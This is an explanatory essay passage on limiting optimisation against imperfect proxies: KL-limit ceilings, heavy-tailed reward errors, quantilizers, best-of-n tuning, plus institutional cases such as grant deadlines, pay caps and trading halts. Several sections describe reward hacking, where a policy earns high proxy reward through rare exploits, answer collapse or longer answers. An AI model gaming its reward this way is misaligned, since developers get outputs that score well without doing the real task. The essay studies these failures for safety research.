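A developer may not know the angle but does know how many comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad and colleagues, whose square-root law appeared in the last section, use that number to derive a ceiling on the gain in the true goal:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

As before, K is the KL limit and M is the number of comparisons. The standard deviation of the true reward among possible responses is σ, and the overlap p is the chance that a response is relevant to a particular prompt.

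The ceiling combines two limits. The first depends on how far the policy may move. When rewards are normally distributed, raising the average by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2, so a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In the model, the rewards of different responses are independent, so the data contain no information about responses that were not compared. A policy can do no better than pick the response with the highest reward among those 2pM, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

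The useful KL budget is therefore log(1 + 2pM), beyond which extra movement cannot raise the ceiling.

| Comparisons | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 4.1 nats | 6.4 nats | 8.7 nats |
| 3 million | 6.4 nats | 8.7 nats | 11.0 nats |

With p = 0.001, ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the budget and raises the ceiling from 3.6σ to 4.2σ. A tenfold error in p shifts the budget by the same amount, and p is hard to measure. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preferences about one prompt carry over to others.

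A ceiling does not show where performance on the true goal starts to fall, or whether it falls at all. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks over-optimisation, but the theorem does not establish that risk. It also does not guarantee that a smaller budget is safe, since a poor reward model could make the policy worse at the true goal well before the ceiling matters.

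They also prove that some choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy can achieve a gain within a constant factor of σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}. This result requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.001, that means at least 8 million comparisons, so the result does not cover either row of the table. The number is so large because the proof uses a comparison between every pair of responses in a chosen set, so even many comparisons cover only a small set.

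The experiments support the slow growth with data more strongly than any particular stopping point. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, √log M explained at least 94.7% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy trained on noisy labels. √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies trained on clean labels.

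Those fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. Each curve also had two free constants and did not include p, so a developer cannot learn from the fits what value of p to use. All the test prompts in the experiments were new, so the reward models had to judge responses that appeared in none of the comparisons. In the theory, however, comparisons carry no information about such responses. The square-root law may therefore hold for reasons the theory does not capture, which makes it riskier to turn the formula into a precise limit.

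### Does the true goal always peak?

Searching for the best stopping point makes sense only if there is one. Suppose the proxy U is the true goal V plus an independent error X, and optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest U. As the first section noted, whether V eventually falls then depends mostly on the tail of X.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay on this model, explains why. Under a bell curve, each further unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high goal combined with a fairly high error. When errors have a heavy tail, it is more likely to come from one enormous error.

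El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases, and the table applies their approach to a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. All three errors have the same standard deviation, about 0.15, so the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.89 in each column. The power-law error is never below 0.1, and it exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5.

| Candidates kept | Average goal, bell-curve error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
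|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

If the proxy's error follows a bell curve, the true goal keeps rising with optimisation, and stopping early only loses some of the gain. If the error is exponential, the true goal levels off, so further optimisation wastes effort but does no harm. If the error follows a power law, the true goal peaks when about the top 10% remain and then returns to where it started. A developer who looked only at the top 10% would rate the power-law proxy the best of the three.

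For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counter-productive. That minimum share is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide sets the minimum too high in the power-law column, where it gives 52% but the peak comes at about 10%. If the error followed a bell curve instead, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would stay informative until selection reached about one in 50 billion.

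Other combinations make the peak harder to predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the goal and the error both follow power laws, but the goal has the thinner tail. The goal rises until selection reaches roughly one candidate in 4 million, then declines. With log-normal error, which is skewed, their numerical results show the goal rising, falling and then rising above its first peak, though they have not proved this pattern and caution that the computation may be unreliable. A patience rule might end such a search at the first peak.

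If the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high proxy never makes the average goal worse than choosing at random, though heavy tails can wipe out the gain. This guarantee is lost when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Extreme selection then favours the worst candidates, and the average goal falls without limit.

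Independence often fails in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of people rating plans, where more complicated plans may have larger effects, good or bad, and may also be harder to evaluate. The essay also acknowledges that training a model differs from picking the highest scorers from a fixed pool.

### How a heavy tail defeats a KL limit

Developers usually control how hard they optimise by limiting the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that no such limit, however strict, is enough when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, because a policy can then obtain an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

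Suppose the starting model's chance of getting a proxy reward above x is 1/x². A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. A new policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average proxy reward by about 20 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the starting model. If the policy instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same 20 with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Since nearly all its responses are unchanged, it may be no more useful than the starting model.

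If rewards follow a bell curve, 0.08 nats could raise the average reward by at most 0.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues make this assumption, and the ceiling they derive relies on the resulting limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary KL penalty, KL divergence and reward will more likely grow together, which may also increase the true goal. They are more worried about holding KL divergence at a fixed value. Larger exploits use up more of that fixed amount, so the policy has to make them rarer or give up some ordinary quality. Lowering quality loses less proxy reward when most of that reward already comes from exploits.

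If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper bound, then the best policy under a KL penalty achieves ever higher values of the goal as the developer weakens the penalty. In that case there is no peak, and a fixed stopping point only saves computing time.

A different measure of distance can block the rare-exploit strategy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in the probability of rare outputs. One version is

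D₂ = log Σ P(y)²/Q(y),

where P is the new policy's probability of output y and Q is the starting model's. In the example, both the one-in-100 and the one-in-100,000 exploits cost 4.6 nats by this measure, so the policy can no longer make an exploit almost free by making it rarer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws. In their experiments, a Rényi penalty kept the proxy closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did. A developer still has to choose the size of the limit, and can't determine where the true goal peaks from a bound on the proxy reward.

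### Finding out which kind of error a proxy has

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses written by a language model. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

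They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would rate unusually highly. The best one was an inefficient exploit because it was so improbable that a policy would need more than 13 nats of KL divergence to use it 1% of the time, which would raise average reward by less than 0.03.

These results are reassuring about the two models, but a sample of 16,000 responses has less than a 2% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a million. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since heavy tails in the goal and the error would rarely cancel out. To check the error directly, a developer would have to measure the true goal for the highest-scoring outputs.

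Light-tailed errors are not enough for the favourable theorem to apply, because it also assumes that the errors are independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured clear peaks in the gold score. If their proxies had light-tailed errors, as the two tested models appear to, those errors must have depended on the goal.

The same problem limits the simplest precaution, capping the reward for each response. A cap removes the heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that it prevents the catastrophe their theorem describes. But the checker Egashira and colleagues used could only pass or fail an answer, so its reward was already capped, and the "python" collapse still happened.

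## What does early stopping mean in institutions, and does it work?

Employers, funders and regulators can also stop people from pursuing a proxy while its score could still rise. They can limit the time people spend on it, cap the reward for it, halt activity when some quantity crosses a threshold, or retire the measure. Institutions often have no held-out measure for deciding when to stop, and some of their stopping rules take effect without anyone checking progress toward the true goal.

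| Form of stopping | What plays the part of the held-out measure | Who decides to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit, such as a short application window | Nothing during the process, only a prior guess at how much preparation is useful | The organiser, in advance |
| Cap on the reward | A prior judgement of what level is good enough | The payer sets the level, and each worker decides whether to continue unpaid |
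| Trigger, such as a trading halt | A monitored quantity, usually the market price itself | An automatic rule |
| Retirement of the measure | Ideally independent evidence about the goal, but often only opinion | A government or manager, after seeing results |

### Short deadlines or none

Sohl-Dickstein's short application window is meant to make researchers submit what they have ready. The US National Science Foundation did nearly the opposite in 2015, when it abolished the twice-yearly deadlines for four of its earth-science grant programmes and let researchers apply at any time. *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016), a blog post that quotes a news report, gives 804 proposals for 2014 and 327 for the eleven months after the change. Marginal Revolution's *The rationality of researchers?* (2016) puts the fall at 59%, which matches those figures but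 compares eleven months with twelve. At the same monthly rate, the fall over a full year would be about 56%.

Researchers with a half-formed idea and a deadline next week have to apply now or wait six months, so many of them apply. Without a deadline, they lose nothing by putting the proposal off for another week, and some never finish it. In *How can the National Science Foundation cope*, the economist Chris Blattman agreed that removing deadlines penalises procrastinators and warned that the effect might not last.

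Later experience suggests that it was not a fluke. The National Science Foundation's *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (2022) reports that the most common outcome in programmes that dropped deadlines was fewer proposals. The NSF's biology directorate dropped its deadlines in 2018 (Charalambakis, 2024, *NSF BIO Shares Updates on 'No Deadline' Policy Metrics*). An article from the University of Houston reports that demand for biology grants halved over a decade, while the success rate rose from 18% in 2011 to 36% in 2020. Much of that decade came before the change, so dropping deadlines can explain only part of the fall.

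A short application window reduces the hours spent on each proposal, while removing the deadline reduces the number of proposals. Suppose 800 researchers each spend 100 hours on a proposal, or 80,000 hours in total. A window that limits each of them to 40 hours cuts the total to 32,000, but an application that takes less work will attract more applicants, and 2,000 of them would bring the total back to 80,000. Removing the deadline leaves about 350 proposals, which take 35,000 hours at 100 hours each. The total would return to 80,000 only if each remaining applicant spent more than twice as long as before.

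Removing deadlines also helps reviewers more than a short window does. The NSF used over 211,000 reviews to judge about 43,000 proposals in its 2021 financial year, roughly five each. At that rate, 450 fewer proposals a year would spare reviewers about 2,200 reviews, whereas a short window would add to their work if it drew more applicants.

Some of the effort that disappears is useful, since writing a proposal can improve the research plan. The NSF hoped that researchers without a deadline would submit better-developed proposals, but its review found only mixed or weak evidence that deadlines affect quality. The review also notes that studies of the NSF's own programmes compare results before and after the change, so other causes could be involved.

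None of this tests Sohl-Dickstein's proposal directly, but it suggests that a deadline by itself generates grant proposals, and a short window would still have a deadline. A short window also limits preparation only if researchers cannot predict when it will open. If a funder opens the same call every March, a laboratory with professional grant writers can start preparing in October.

### Caps on the reward

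Under a cap, scores above a certain level earn no extra reward. This removes the reason to game the measure further, but it also removes the reward for further real improvement, because a payer who needs a cap usually can't tell the two apart. In the first section's example, the true goal is x − x²/20, which peaks at 5 when x = 10. If people cared only about the reward, a cap at x = 10 would keep them at that peak, while a cap at x = 5 or x = 15 would leave the goal at 3.75. The payer therefore needs some idea of where the peak is, as a developer does when setting a KL penalty.

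A cap also creates a point where the value of effort suddenly changes, and people adjust their behaviour in response. *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes a large American contact-lens manufacturer that paid its salespeople a salary plus a commission on sales between a quota and a ceiling. Sales counts restarted every quarter, and the company could change a salesperson's quota based on their results.

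Suppose the quota is $300,000, the ceiling is $500,000 and the commission is 5%. A salesperson who reaches $500,000 two weeks before the quarter ends earns no commission on another $20,000 order, but could earn $1,000 on it if the doctor orders next quarter instead. A colleague stuck at $200,000, below the quota, has the same reason to wait. A high total this quarter might also bring a higher quota next time.

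Misra and Nair found this pattern in the company's records on 82 salespeople over three years, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives*. Those who were close to the ceiling, or too far below the quota, eased off until the next period began. The effect was regular enough that the researchers could predict a person's sales for the rest of the quarter from their distance to the ceiling or the quota.

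At the start of 2009, the company adopted a new plan without quotas. Rigoglioso (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month. Because the whole plan changed, the ceiling's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes, and the comparison is before and after at a single company. Sales revenue was also close to what the company wanted, so a cap had little harm to prevent. Caps are more useful where a high score can be misleading.

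Medical records are such a case. Since 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) has paid general practices in the United Kingdom according to the quality of care they record. It originally supplied 20–25% of a practice's income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England* describes how the payments are capped. For each indicator, a practice earns more points as the share of its patients who meet the standard rises from a lower threshold to an upper one, but earns no more above that.

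*Mind the gap!* gives a rate of £124.60 per point for a typical practice. If an indicator carried 10 points, spread evenly as achievement rose from 40% to 90% of patients, each percentage point in that range would earn the practice about £25, and any increase above 90% would earn nothing. The practice would then have no financial reason to treat the last tenth of patients, who may be the hardest to treat.

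The evidence on whether practices stop at the payment ceiling is mixed. Richardson (2013), in *Quality-based payment in health care*, found distinct changes in practices' behaviour at the ceilings. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* found that practices in a small sample still gave the specified care to the vast majority of patients, even where the ceiling was fairly low. Doctors have professional reasons to treat patients even after the payment stops, so a cap prevents less real improvement among people who value the work for its own sake.

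Raising a cap shows how much improvement it may have been preventing. In 2008, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham began paying its 31 practices to reach more ambitious targets than the national ones. *Impact of ‘Stretch’ Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (Pape, Huckvale and colleagues, 2015) compared them with practices in the rest of England. The share of patients with high blood pressure who met the target rose by 3.7 percentage points more in the borough than elsewhere.

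Practices are allowed to leave patients out of the calculation for reasons such as refusing treatment, and they did this more often once the targets rose. For high blood pressure, the share of patients left out was 5.3 percentage points higher than expected from the earlier trend. Among the patients who still counted, the share with controlled blood pressure did not change significantly, and average blood pressure did not improve. Some of the extra exclusions may have been justified, but the higher scores did not reflect better control.

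A second threshold applies to each patient, whose blood pressure has to be at or below a target to count. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that readings which counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and were at the target. The cap on a practice's total doesn't prevent this, because a practice still below the cap gains from every reading it can nudge down to the target.

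### Trading halts

A trigger stops activity when a monitored quantity crosses a set threshold. Stock exchange circuit breakers, for example, suspend trading after a large price move. The pause is supposed to give traders time to assess the news and find buyers, so that they do not sell only because others are selling.

China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index crossed both thresholds, reaching the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it crossed both again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It denied that the circuit breaker had caused the fall but accepted that it had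 a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches.

An investor who needs cash by the evening can wait while the index is down 3%. At 6%, waiting may mean being unable to sell until the next day, so the investor sells at once and pushes the index closer to the 7% drop that halts trading. Others who expect this have a reason to sell even sooner. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of a market with such a rule. In the model, the rule lowers prices and makes them more volatile before any halt occurs, and it makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

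Evidence from real markets is more mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share could rise or fall in a day. Traders anticipated the upper limit, and prices rose markedly faster as they neared it. There was only weak evidence that prices also fell faster as they neared the lower limit.

The Chinese episode doesn't settle the question either. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 26 January, with no circuit breaker in force, the index still fell by about 6%.

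American experience has been more favourable. The market-wide rule there pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, pauses it again at 13%, and closes the market at 20%. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the index fell by 7% on four days but never by 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, their own industry had helped to design the rules, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts.

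A much shorter pause also seems to have helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in an important stock-index futures contract for five seconds. According to the American regulators' report, selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices steadied and began to recover soon after.

The design of the rules may explain much of the contrast. In China, a further move of two percentage points after the pause closed the market for the day. In the United States, the index had to fall another six points after the first pause to trigger a second short one, and 13 points after the first to close the market. Moves of 5% had also been fairly common in China in 2015, so an ordinary bad day could trigger the pause there. The pause in 2010 depended on waiting orders that other traders couldn't see, which made it hard for them to trade ahead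 of it.

A trading halt also lacks a true held-out measure, because the index that triggers it is a result of the trading the rule is meant to control. Traders who fear a halt can therefore trigger it by selling.

### Retiring a measure

Retiring a proxy stops people from pursuing it by removing the reward completely. QOF offers two large natural experiments, because England withdrew payment for many indicators in 2014 and Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016.

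*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018) followed 12 of the retired indicators in 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell on all 12 in the first year, but barely changed on six indicators that practices were still paid for. The largest fall was 62.3 percentage points, in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure.

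So many doctors are unlikely to have stopped giving advice overnight. Many had probably just stopped recording it in the form the scheme required. But thyroid test results enter the patient's record automatically, and testing fell by 12.1 points among patients with an underactive thyroid, which suggests that care changed as well as record-keeping.

Scotland provides a better comparison because England kept its remaining payments. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 16 indicators in the two countries. Twelve had fallen significantly in Scotland relative to England one year after Scotland withdrew the payments, and ten had after three years. How much an indicator fell depended heavily on how the information reached the record.

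| Indicator | How it enters the record | Scotland relative to England after three years, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Controlled blood pressure in patients with hypertension | Staff enter a value, or mention it in free text that does not count | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar below the highest of three limits in diabetes | Laboratory result, automatically | −5.0 |
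| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Electronic prescription | −1.4, not significant |

The blood-pressure figure could arise without any patient getting worse, because the scheme counts a missing reading as a failure. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, measures 95 of them and finds 80 under control. If it later measures only 80 patients and the same proportion of those measured are under control, its score falls from 80% to about 67%.

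Morales and colleagues give most weight to the laboratory and prescription data, which are hard to distort, and conclude that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on care. They add that fewer ticked boxes may still reflect some lost care, since a busy practice might drop mental health plans and foot examinations, which take time.

Withdrawing an incentive does not always cause a large fall in performance. An earlier study of eight retired indicators found no decline, but Morales and colleagues point out that other payments still indirectly rewarded seven of them. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, 29 of 36 practices left QOF, without losing money, for a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, found a small but statistically significant reduction in these practices'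 performance on the old indicators.

A fall in a retired proxy is therefore weak evidence of harm, because successful retirement would also lower a score that gaming had inflated. To judge retirement, an institution has to know what happened to the things the proxy left out, and there is little evidence on this. Ho and colleagues report that 19 indicators with no payments attached were a median of 1.9 points worse than expected three years after QOF began, perhaps because practices gave them less attention. Nobody collected the data needed to tell whether such care recovered after Scotland ended the scheme.

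Both research teams recommend measurement that does not depend on the payments. Morales and colleagues want data collection to continue after an indicator is retired, in a form affected as little as possible by changes in record-keeping. For example, prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs could supplement the recorded readings. Such data would serve as a held-out measure only if the health service started collecting them before it needed to decide.

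### Foresight, and no checkpoint to restore

People adjust their behavior when they know a stop is planned. The salespeople delayed orders until the count restarted, and investors may sell early to avoid being locked in. In ordinary training, a developer's plan to stop at step 500 does not change how the model behaves before then.

Expecting a scheme to end early can make gaming more profitable than real improvement. Suppose a practice has time for only one of two projects. Better care for diabetic patients costs 10 to set up and brings in 4 a year in payments. Gaming the records costs 1 a year and brings in 2. If the practice expects the scheme to last five years, it can expect to earn a net 10 from better care and 5 from gaming. If it expects the scheme to end after two years, better care would lose 2 and gaming would still earn 2. Keeping the date secret would not help if practices expected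 the scheme to end soon.

A developer who stops training too late can go back to a saved checkpoint, but a health service cannot restore its earlier practices just by withdrawing a payment. Staff have already reorganised their work around the indicators, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the money may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality. Morales and colleagues cite a study of screening for problem drinking in England. Payments introduced in 2008 brought no benefit, and when they ended in 2015, screening quickly fell below its 2008 level.

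Across 14 groups of QOF indicators with data on both changes, introducing payments raised recorded quality by a median of 1.4 percentage points above trend after three years, and withdrawing them lowered it by 3.9. The difference may overstate the lasting damage, because quality was already rising before 2004 and the 1.4 estimate assumes it would have kept rising at the same rate without the payments.

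An institution can prepare for this by introducing a measure in some places and not others. The places without it show roughly what would have happened if the measure had not been introduced. Comparing the two groups can reveal a decline while the scheme is still small enough to end without much disruption, though it can't restore the old habits in places that adopted the measure.

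## Can one rule combine randomness with limited optimisation?

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a rule that limits how hard an AI system optimises and leaves the final choice to chance. The designer starts with a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks one of the remaining actions at random, with the same relative odds as in the trusted distribution. At q = 1, the system imitates the trusted distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the system comes to pick the action with the highest proxy score.

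In the abstract reproduced by MIRI, Taylor describes a system designed to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the plans human traders would try makes a fortune by crashing the market, and that plan ranks highest. A profit maximiser would always choose it, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

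### Where the bound comes from

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the starting distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping the top fraction q and rescaling makes each surviving action 1/q times as likely, and an action on the boundary gains less. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

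The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value in the starting distribution. Counting a crash as a cost of 1 and anything else as 0 gives the figure of one in 10,000. The designer doesn't have to know what the cost is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

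Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher proxy score with the same guarantee. Suppose a rule can make each action at most 100 times as likely as before. It scores highest by raising the top-scoring action's probability a hundredfold, then the next action's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after the top 1%, so the rule is a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection against rare exploits. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, a policy raised the probability of an output from one in a million to one in 100 while diverging from the starting distribution by only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges much more, by log 100 or 4.6 nats, but cannot raise the probability of that output above one in 10,000.

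### Choosing the fraction

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) turns the bound into a guarantee about the true goal. If the proxy leaves out a harm that averages k in the starting distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The table shows this guarantee for proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with k = 0.02.

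| Fraction kept, q | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

With these scores, the best fraction is √(2k), or 0.2 here. Imitation gives the best guarantee once k reaches 0.5. The designer needs an estimate of k to choose q, much as the rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an angle. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, lists the method's main shortcoming as the difficulty of assessing what counts as "good enough".

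The bound also depends on the cost never being negative. Suppose half of human actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1, so the average hidden cost is 0. If the proxy ranks all the harmful actions first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps only those, and the average rises to 1. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but costs are not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

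Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot should travel forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. Carey trained quantilizers, which were networks that copied the top fraction of recorded human attempts, and compared them with agents that maximised the proxy. The maximisers did badly at the true task in all three cases, and the quantilizers did better.

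The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. Copying the top 1% of attempts clearly beat imitation for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task of the three for which the theory gives a guarantee. The pinball data consisted of 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games.

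### Objections and replies

The rule multiplies any risk in the starting distribution. If one human plan in a thousand would be disastrous, q = 0.01 allows a disaster in one case out of ten. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that can be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output. A natural substitute is a model trained to predict what people do, but its mistakes weaken the bound. If people would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times and the model gives it a one-in-10,000 chance, the permitted risk is a hundred times higher than the designer thinks.

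Ambitious tasks seem to need a small q, which brings back strong optimisation. If one human plan in a billion would solve some open problem in chemistry, the system will find such a plan reliably only when q is about one in a billion. The bound then permits a billion times the human risk, which rules out almost nothing. The essay *When to use quantilization* proposes keeping the method for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, but leaves open whether any important task qualifies.

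A designer could also discard the very highest scorers, where exploits are most likely. According to one answer in the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, this can work for a single choice if the dangerous actions lie around the 99.99th percentile and the 99th is good enough, as might be true of stacking blocks. A designer who knew the distributions of the goal and of a heavy-tailed error could, according to the same answer, calculate the best percentile and always choose it, without randomness. But the result can be very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

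When each choice can cause harm by itself, the risks add up over repeated choices. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each choice and q = 0.01, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 choices could reach 63%, compared with 1% for the person. The expected number of disasters is still at most 100 times the human figure.

The bound can fail completely when harm takes several steps. For example, an accident might require three steps, each harmless on its own, and a person might take each one independently 1% of the time, so the human risk is one in a million. A quantilizer that picks each step separately with q = 0.01 might take all three every time, making the accident certain. If it picks the whole three-step plan in one draw, the risk stays at one in 10,000 or less, but it also optimises each step less. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the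 method to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. It assumes that costs are independent across repeated choices, and the three-step accident appears to break that assumption.

Taylor's quantilizer proposal answers an older objection to limited optimisation, which is that a system that only has to pass a threshold could do so by building a second system that maximises without limit. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the people whose actions it samples from rarely would.

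According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), all such designs rest on the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designer wants. This is doubtful when the exploit is easier. For example, writing a longer answer takes less skill than writing a correct one, so even mild optimisation of a reward that favours length can produce longer answers instead of correct ones.

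### Best-of-n and its random versions

The nearest method in common use is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, so n sets the strength of optimisation.

To see how strong it is, rank the starting model's answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has the density nu^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n + (n − 1)E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, the result is

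log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Ties between scores can only lower it.

Best-of-n can choose only from the n answers the model wrote, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely and has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. At n = 16, its chosen answer is at the 94th percentile of the proxy on average, compared with the 97th for the quantilizer. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem that a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score possible under its cost bound. But best-of-16 needs only 16 answers, while approximating the quantilizer might require generating 1,600 and picking at random from the top 100.

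Soft best-of-n picks one of n answers at random, with each answer's chance proportional to exp(λ × its score). If three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and λ = 5, their chances are about 57%, 35% and 8%. At λ = 0 the choice ignores the scores, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The developer can therefore adjust the optimisation pressure smoothly by changing λ, without changing n.

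*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The number of answers is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. For a given average proxy score, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. The developer can therefore adjust a single setting, μ, and stay close to the most efficient trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. The randomness doesn't hide anything from an opponent or reduce the gain from an exploit.

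### How HedgeTune finds the peak

None of these methods includes a way to choose its setting. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune calculates the setting from a set of responses that have both a proxy score and a true or gold score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles to show how true quality varies with proxy rank. Chosen answers have density nu^(n−1) at percentile u, so the algorithm can calculate the average true score for every n without generating new responses. It then solves for the n at which the slope of that average with respect to n is zero.

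Suppose the average true score at percentile u is u − 0.6u¹⁵. It rises to 0.80 at about the 85th percentile, then falls to 0.40 at the top. The average true score under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − 0.6n/(n + 15).

| n | KL divergence, nats | Average proxy percentile | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 86% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99% | 0.47 |
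| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 0.41 |
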